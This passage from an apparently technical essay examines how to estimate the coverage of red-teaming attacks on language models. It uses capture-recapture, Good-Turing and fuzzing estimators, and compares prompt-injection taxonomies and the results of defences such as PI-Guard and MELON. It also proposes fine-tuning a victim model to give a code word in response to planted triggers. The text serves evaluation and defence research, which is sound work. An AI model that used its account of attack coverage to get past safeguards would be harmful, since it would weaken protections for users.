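The logit turns a probability into log-odds. The terms $\alpha_i$ and $\delta_j$ are the general strength of attacker $i$ and the general weakness of defence $j$. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is what is specific to that pair, such as a fault that the attacker found and the defence left open. The random effects $u_{ir}$ and $w_{js}$ represent luck in attacker run $r$ and defence run $s$, and $q_p$ represents the difficulty of prompt $p$. The model can estimate the variation due to luck from all the attackers together instead of from three runs at a time. PPO is so much more erratic than the others that it may need its own variance.

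A cell with no successes has infinite log-odds, but a Bayesian version with mild prior assumptions keeps the estimates finite. It can also generate thousands of tables that fit the data, so the researchers can report how often Active Attacks comes first or a cycle appears.

In its report, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Researchers reporting red-teaming results have to make a similar distinction. The printed numbers almost entirely settle whether three particular attackers beat three particular defences. Whether the method will succeed again depends on the variation between runs, and whether it will work on other models depends on the variation between victim models.

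None of these methods corrects a biased judge. Arawjo shows that a judge can agree well with people and still produce false findings, and recommends having people label a random sample of the results. If $J_i$ is the judge's verdict on prompt $i$, $H_i$ is a person's verdict, and people label $m$ of the $N$ prompts, the corrected success rate in its simplest form is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} (H_i - J_i).$$

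If the judge reports 31% and overstates the rate by five percentage points in the labelled sample, the corrected rate is 26%, with a wider interval to allow for the size of that sample. The judge's errors may differ between attackers and between defences, so each important cell needs its own labels. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly advise reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. This is quick for the smallest cells, since someone could read the two prompts and ten replies behind the 0.07% in a few minutes, but finding attacks that the judge missed would take a larger sample.

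## Estimating the failure modes that no attacker has found

More runs would make the numbers in a cross-evaluation table more precise, but failure modes that no attacker ever visits don't affect those numbers, however many the victim has. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. Their methods, and a few from software testing, can estimate how much a search has missed, but each relies on assumptions that need support from outside the table.

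### Capture-recapture

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake.

The same calculation works for faults. Suppose two red teams search a model separately. One finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 faults, or 40%, so its own 40 faults are probably about 40% of the total. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the overlap, the estimated total is

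$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100.$$

The two teams found 58 different faults out of an estimated total of about 100, which leaves about 42 that neither has found. The standard error of the total is about 19, because the estimate depends on only 12 faults that both teams found.

The formula assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other fault to be found by the other team. In practice, some faults are easier for every team to find. Suppose a model has 20 easy faults and 80 hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each easy fault and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. Each team finds 34 faults on average, and about 19.4 of them are on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of 34 × 34 / 19.4, or about 60 faults, when there are actually 100. The estimate is too low because both teams find most of the easy faults, which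 increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is.

If $p$ and $q$ are the two teams' chances of finding a given fault, and a bar means the average over all $N$ faults, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\overline{pq}}.$$

The estimate is too low when the same faults are easy for both teams to find, and too high when the teams specialise in different faults. The GFlowNet and PPO may specialise in this way on the Qwen victim, since their printed prompts cover different subjects. If the two lists had no faults in common, the estimate would be infinite.

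Software engineers began using capture-recapture for inspections in the early 1990s. Several reviewers read the same design or code separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects is used to estimate the total number, which helps the team decide whether to inspect it again. When researchers compared these estimates with known numbers of defects, they tended to be too low, especially with only two or three reviewers. Some versions of the method allow for defects that are harder to find than others, but these need more reviewers.

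Kwon and colleagues make a capture-recapture argument for S-GFN's coverage, though they don't use the formula. They infer from the table that S-GFN found every fault that GFN found. If so, $m$ equals the length of GFN's list, and the formula implies that S-GFN has found every fault in the victim. That conclusion holds only if GFN's discoveries are a fair sample of all the faults, but the two attackers have so much in common that they probably find the same easy ones. A sample from human red-teamers or user reports would be a much better test of S-GFN's coverage.

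A red team would also have to decide when two attackers have found the same fault. It could repair the fault behind one attacker's prompt and check whether the other attacker's prompt still works.

### Good-Turing estimates

The Good-Turing method, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, needs only one search. If an attacker has had $n$ successes and $f_1$ kinds of attack have appeared exactly once, the chance that its next success will be of a new kind is about

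$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Kinds that have appeared exactly once are called singletons. To see why they are informative, take a kind that makes up a share $p$ of the attacker's successes. The chance that it first appears immediately after the first $n$ successes is $p(1-p)^n$. The chance that it appears exactly once among the first $n$ is $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Dividing the second expression by $n$ makes it almost identical to the first, and this is still true when each is summed over all kinds.

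Kwon and colleagues report the number of successful prompts and the number of clusters for each attacker. They don't report the number of singletons, which are clusters containing only one prompt, but the two counts limit how many there can be. Jailbreak-R1 had 79 successes in 78 clusters, so one cluster must contain two prompts and the other 77 one each. The table applies the same arithmetic to the other attackers. PPO's figures are averages over three runs, and the rest are single counts.

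| Attacker | Successes | Clusters | Possible singletons | Chance that the next success is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 77 | 97% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 28 to 32 | 74 to 84% |
| In-context learning | 29 | 23 | 17 to 22 | 59 to 76% |
| S-GFN | 976 | 107 | 0 to 106 | 0 to 11% |
| GFN | 962 | 15 | 0 to 14 | 0 to 1.5% |
| PPO | 939 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.2% |

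Jailbreak-R1's search is far from exhausted, because almost every success is unlike the ones before it. PPO's search is nearly exhausted, but it has found only three kinds of attack. PPO's low figure therefore means that this trained copy has little more to find, not that the victim has few faults left. Another copy trained with a new random seed might settle on different faults.

For a developer who pays by the prompt, the success rate also matters. About 7.5% of further Jailbreak-R1 prompts would succeed in a new way, compared with at most 10.4% for S-GFN and 0.2% for PPO. Jailbreak-R1 and S-GFN could be about equally productive, despite very different success rates. Kwon and colleagues could settle this by publishing the number of singletons.

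These figures also depend on how similar two prompts must be to share a cluster. Kwon and colleagues use a similarity threshold of 0.7. When they raise it, GFN and S-GFN continue to gain clusters, while most of the other attackers level off. A strict enough threshold would put every prompt in its own cluster and make the Good-Turing estimate 100% for every attacker. HDBSCAN, another clustering method, found only 8 clusters for Jailbreak-R1, so at most 7 could be singletons and the estimate could be at most 9%. Even that limit may mean little, because HDBSCAN normally sets isolated points aside as noise, and the Good-Turing estimate depends on counting them.

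The diagonal of the cross-evaluation table can help choose a threshold. If training blocks all the kinds of attack in its data and no others, then on fresh prompts the share of an attacker's success rate that remains against its own defence should equal the chance that a success is of a new kind. For Jailbreak-R1, the Good-Turing estimate of this share is 97%, but the measured share was only 3.5%. Training on about 80 distinct prompts, plus the two public collections used in every defence, stopped nearly everything. Most of the 78 clusters therefore can't be separate failure modes that each need their own repair.

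For GFN, the estimate is at most 1.5% and the surviving share is 5.0%, so either training only partly fixed some known faults or the clusters are too broad. A team could adjust the threshold until the two figures roughly agree, which would make its clusters match failure modes more closely.

Cluster counts are also useful for interpreting the off-diagonal cells, where a high success rate may reflect only a single fault. S-GFN gets about 231 prompts past the GFN defence, and these form 43 clusters, so at most 18% of further successes would be of a new kind. Jailbreak-R1 gets only about 30 prompts past the same defence, but they form about 30 clusters. By this measure, the defence is still open to many kinds of Jailbreak-R1 attack, even though Jailbreak-R1's success rate is only 2.96%.

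### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each input corresponds to an animal an ecologist has caught, and each path through the code corresponds to a species.

Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on a library that decodes JPEG images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. To estimate the total number of paths, Böhme used Chao1, a formula from ecology:

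$$\hat S = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Here $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of species found so far and $f_2$ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. With 70 such paths, the estimated total was about 6,370, so AFL had found 78% of them. The estimated share was 98% after a day and 99.7% by the end of the week (5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths).

The estimates of the total were less steady than those percentages suggest. The figures after one day imply a total of about 5,200 paths, but AFL later found nearly 200 more than that. Across six programs and a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found reasonably low bias, which shrank as the number of inputs grew.

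Chao1 is much less reliable with the small samples in red-teaming. For Jailbreak-R1 it gives about 3,000 clusters, because only one cluster contained two prompts. If one more pair of prompts had happened to match, leaving 77 clusters, the estimate would have fallen to about 1,470.

Böhme notes that all such claims hold only for the inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and its ways of altering them. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) uses the same limit to define the quantity it estimates, the number of code elements within a fuzzer's search space. The equivalent estimate for an attacker that writes only single prompts would exclude every fault that needs several turns of conversation.

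Later work has mostly dealt with the assumption that every input is an independent draw from the same distribution. Fuzzers such as AFL violate it because they use what they have found to choose what to try next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the search. They call this adaptive bias and propose two new classes of estimators to deal with it. Other researchers have suggested that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out to test this idea in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. It is hard to test on programs whose true reachable coverage is unknown. Earlier evaluations had found that estimates of reachable coverage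 tend to be too low.

Good-Turing can also overestimate the remaining risk. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) examines estimates that treat pieces of code as independent, although a line inside an "if" statement can run only when the program reaches that statement. One rare input may then produce a chain of singletons, which inflates the estimate considerably.

Red-teaming avoids some of these problems. Kwon and colleagues finish training an attacker before sampling its 1,024 prompts, so the prompts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Each successful prompt also belongs to just one cluster. The estimates would be much less reliable for prompts collected during training or from attackers that revise their prompts after each failure.

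### Coverage of a taxonomy

Another way to measure what a search has missed is to start with a list of possible attacks. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) does this for prompt injection, using a taxonomy called PIAtlas. The taxonomy sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, regardless of what the attacker wants the model to do. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

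Technique coverage is the share of these categories that produce at least one successful injection against a given model over a whole benchmark. A language model labels each injection three separate times from its text alone, and a label normally counts if at least two of the three runs agree. To save money, the search for each test scenario stops at the first success, so techniques that would have worked later are not counted.

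The measure separates breadth from success rate quite well. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an attacker called Climbing the Hill broke 84.1% of scenarios but covered 21 of the 34 techniques. AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis built, broke 42.9% in the configuration designed for breadth and covered 31. Because more successes give an attacker more chances to cover techniques, Damianakis and Psounis also compared random samples of 98 successes from each attacker. AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, a third attacker called PIMiner averaged 20.4, and Climbing the Hill averaged 16.5.

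AutoPI has an advantage here because it writes an injection for each sub-technique on the same list that is later used to grade it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also measured the distance between injections without using the taxonomy. AutoPI and PIMiner were about level with one text representation, and PIMiner was ahead with another. AutoPI led with both on the harder scenarios, which the benchmark's standard injection doesn't break. These results support the claim that AutoPI's attacks are varied, though its lead over PIMiner is less secure than the taxonomy results alone suggest.

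These results also allow a small test of capture-recapture. AutoPI covered 31 techniques, the three rival attackers together covered 28, and 25 were common to both. The estimated total is 31 × 28 / 25, or 34.7, close to the 34 in the taxonomy. But this was an easy test, because the attackers had found all 34 between them and the formula never gives less than the number already found. The formula also estimates only how many of the listed techniques work, so it doesn't count any that are missing from the list.

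Counting distinct vulnerabilities can change which defence looks best. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result from *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automated search for prompt-injection faults in AI agents. *ASPIRE* counts each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and location of the injected text as one vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds. He, Mitra and colleagues ran the search against an agent with no added defence and then with each of three defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, PI-Guard uses a trained detector, and MELON reruns the agent with the user's task hidden to see which actions don't depend on that task.

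| Defence | Success rate on AgentDojo | Success rate on AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |

PI-Guard lowered the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. All six injection methods still worked against every defence. The difference in vulnerability counts (78 against 84) is small, and another run could reverse it. ASPIRE also adapts its search to each defence, so a missing combination may not have been tested. Even so, the success rate and the number of vulnerabilities can clearly rank systems differently. In another experiment, a version of ASPIRE that only refined known leads succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

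Measured coverage depends on the choice of list as much as on the search. ASPIRE succeeded through all 27 places where an attacker could put text (100%), but triggered only 52 of the 90 tools with which the agents could change something (58%). ASPIRE also generates new consequences as it runs, so its 96 vulnerabilities are not a share of any known total.

A taxonomy's total is known, but it counts only what someone thought to include. PIAtlas leaves out where the attacker places the text and what the attacker wants, and AutoPI doesn't use the meaningless strings of characters that optimisation programs can find. AutoPI also tries one sub-technique at a time, although real injections often combine several, and the 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 possible pairs. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the total will grow as people catalogue new techniques, so an attacker's coverage could fall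 even if neither the attacker nor the victim changes.

Broad categories can also hide faults. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind tests in which a Gemini model resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general search evidently hadn't exhausted that technique, even if it had succeeded with the technique often enough for it to count as covered.

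A category for attacks that fit nowhere else would help show what a taxonomy lacks. If labellers keep putting successful attacks there, the taxonomy is incomplete. An empty category is weaker evidence that the taxonomy is complete, particularly when the attackers used the same taxonomy to write their prompts.

### Held-out attackers

A leave-one-attacker-out test treats one known attacker as if it were still unknown. Researchers train the victim on the prompts of all the other attackers, test it against the one left out, and repeat this for each attacker. A developer would train on every attack available and then face new ones, so this test is closer to practice than an ordinary cross-evaluation table, in which each defence learns from only one attacker.

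The *Stable-GFlowNet* table roughly indicates how such a test would turn out. If training on several sets of prompts blocks everything that training on each set alone would block, a combined defence should let through no more than the best single defence in it. The attack left out would then succeed at most 0.03% of the time for GFN, 0.55% for Jailbreak-R1 and 0.23% for Rainbow Teaming, because S-GFN's prompts would still be in the training data. If S-GFN were left out, it could succeed up to 22.53% of the time. The average of the four rates would look reassuring, but it could understate the risk to a developer who didn't yet have S-GFN.

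Related attackers also need to be held out together. If GFN's prompts stay in the training data when S-GFN is held out, the test measures how well the defence resists an attacker similar to one it was trained against. Removing both would better indicate how well it would resist a new family of attackers.

There are few attackers to learn from. Even if the attackers in a table were a random sample of all the methods people might use, four held-out results would leave about a one in five chance that a new attacker would do better than all four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 held-out results. Real attackers are not a random sample, and a new one trained specifically against the finished defence is much more likely to outdo them all.

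Tests on unseen attacks give some support to the idea that breadth matters. Damianakis and Psounis cite jailbreak research in which models resisted unseen attacks better when the training attacks covered more skills, with the amount of training data fixed. They also describe a prompt-injection study in which researchers added machine-generated attacks, most of them based on two templates, to a model's safety training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Training on a narrow set can therefore make a model more vulnerable to attacks outside the table.

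### Planted faults

All of these methods would be easier to trust if researchers could compare them with a known answer. Software testers get one through error seeding, in which they add, say, 50 faults to a program and let a test team search without knowing where they are. If the team finds 20 of the planted faults and 30 that were already there, it has found 40% of the planted ones. If the original faults are equally hard to find, there were about 75 of them. This is a form of capture-recapture, with planted faults instead of marked fish.

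Mutation testing applies the idea on a larger scale. Testers make many small changes to a program and count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, their tests detect. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that species estimates apply here too, if each mutant is treated as a species. The estimated total is then the number of mutants that the tests could eventually detect.

In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose generating whole programs whose maximum coverage is known. They automatically convert a set of grammatical rules into a program that reads text following those rules. They include some rules that the program can never use, which creates code that no input can reach. An estimator that always reported complete coverage would therefore fail the test. They plan to compare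 12 estimators and check whether the true maximum lies within each one's 90% confidence interval.

Liyanage and colleagues propose a consistency check for 32 real programs where the true total is unknown. The estimators record which pieces of code appear in each period of fuzzing, and the estimated total shouldn't change much whether a period is 15 or 60 minutes long. A red team could likewise divide an attacker's prompts into batches of different sizes and see whether the estimated number of failure modes stays about the same. A large change would show that the estimate is unreliable, although a stable estimate could still be wrong.

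A similar experiment could test a cross-evaluation table directly. Researchers could fine-tune a victim to give a harmless code word in response to 50 unusual kinds of request. To check that these 50 faults were separate failure modes, they would repair each one alone in a fresh copy of the victim and confirm that the other 49 remained. They would then train attackers with a reward for eliciting the code word, build the defences and fill in the table as usual.

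Using the list of planted faults, the researchers could count how many each attacker had found and compare the counts with the table. If one attacker dominated another, they could check whether it had found all of the other's faults. They could measure how far the training had spread by looking at faults that a defence had closed but that its attacker never found. They could also remove some attackers from the analysis to test how well capture-recapture or Good-Turing predicted the faults that only those attackers had found. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues tested their tables on a victim with known faults.

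The results would apply to natural faults only if the planted ones resembled them. If the planted faults are too easy to find, every attacker will appear to have high coverage. Faults added by a short round of fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to remove by another round, which would make the defences look better than they are. Researchers could vary how they plant the faults, for example by adding some during the victim's original training, and check whether the attackers' ranking in the table stays the same.
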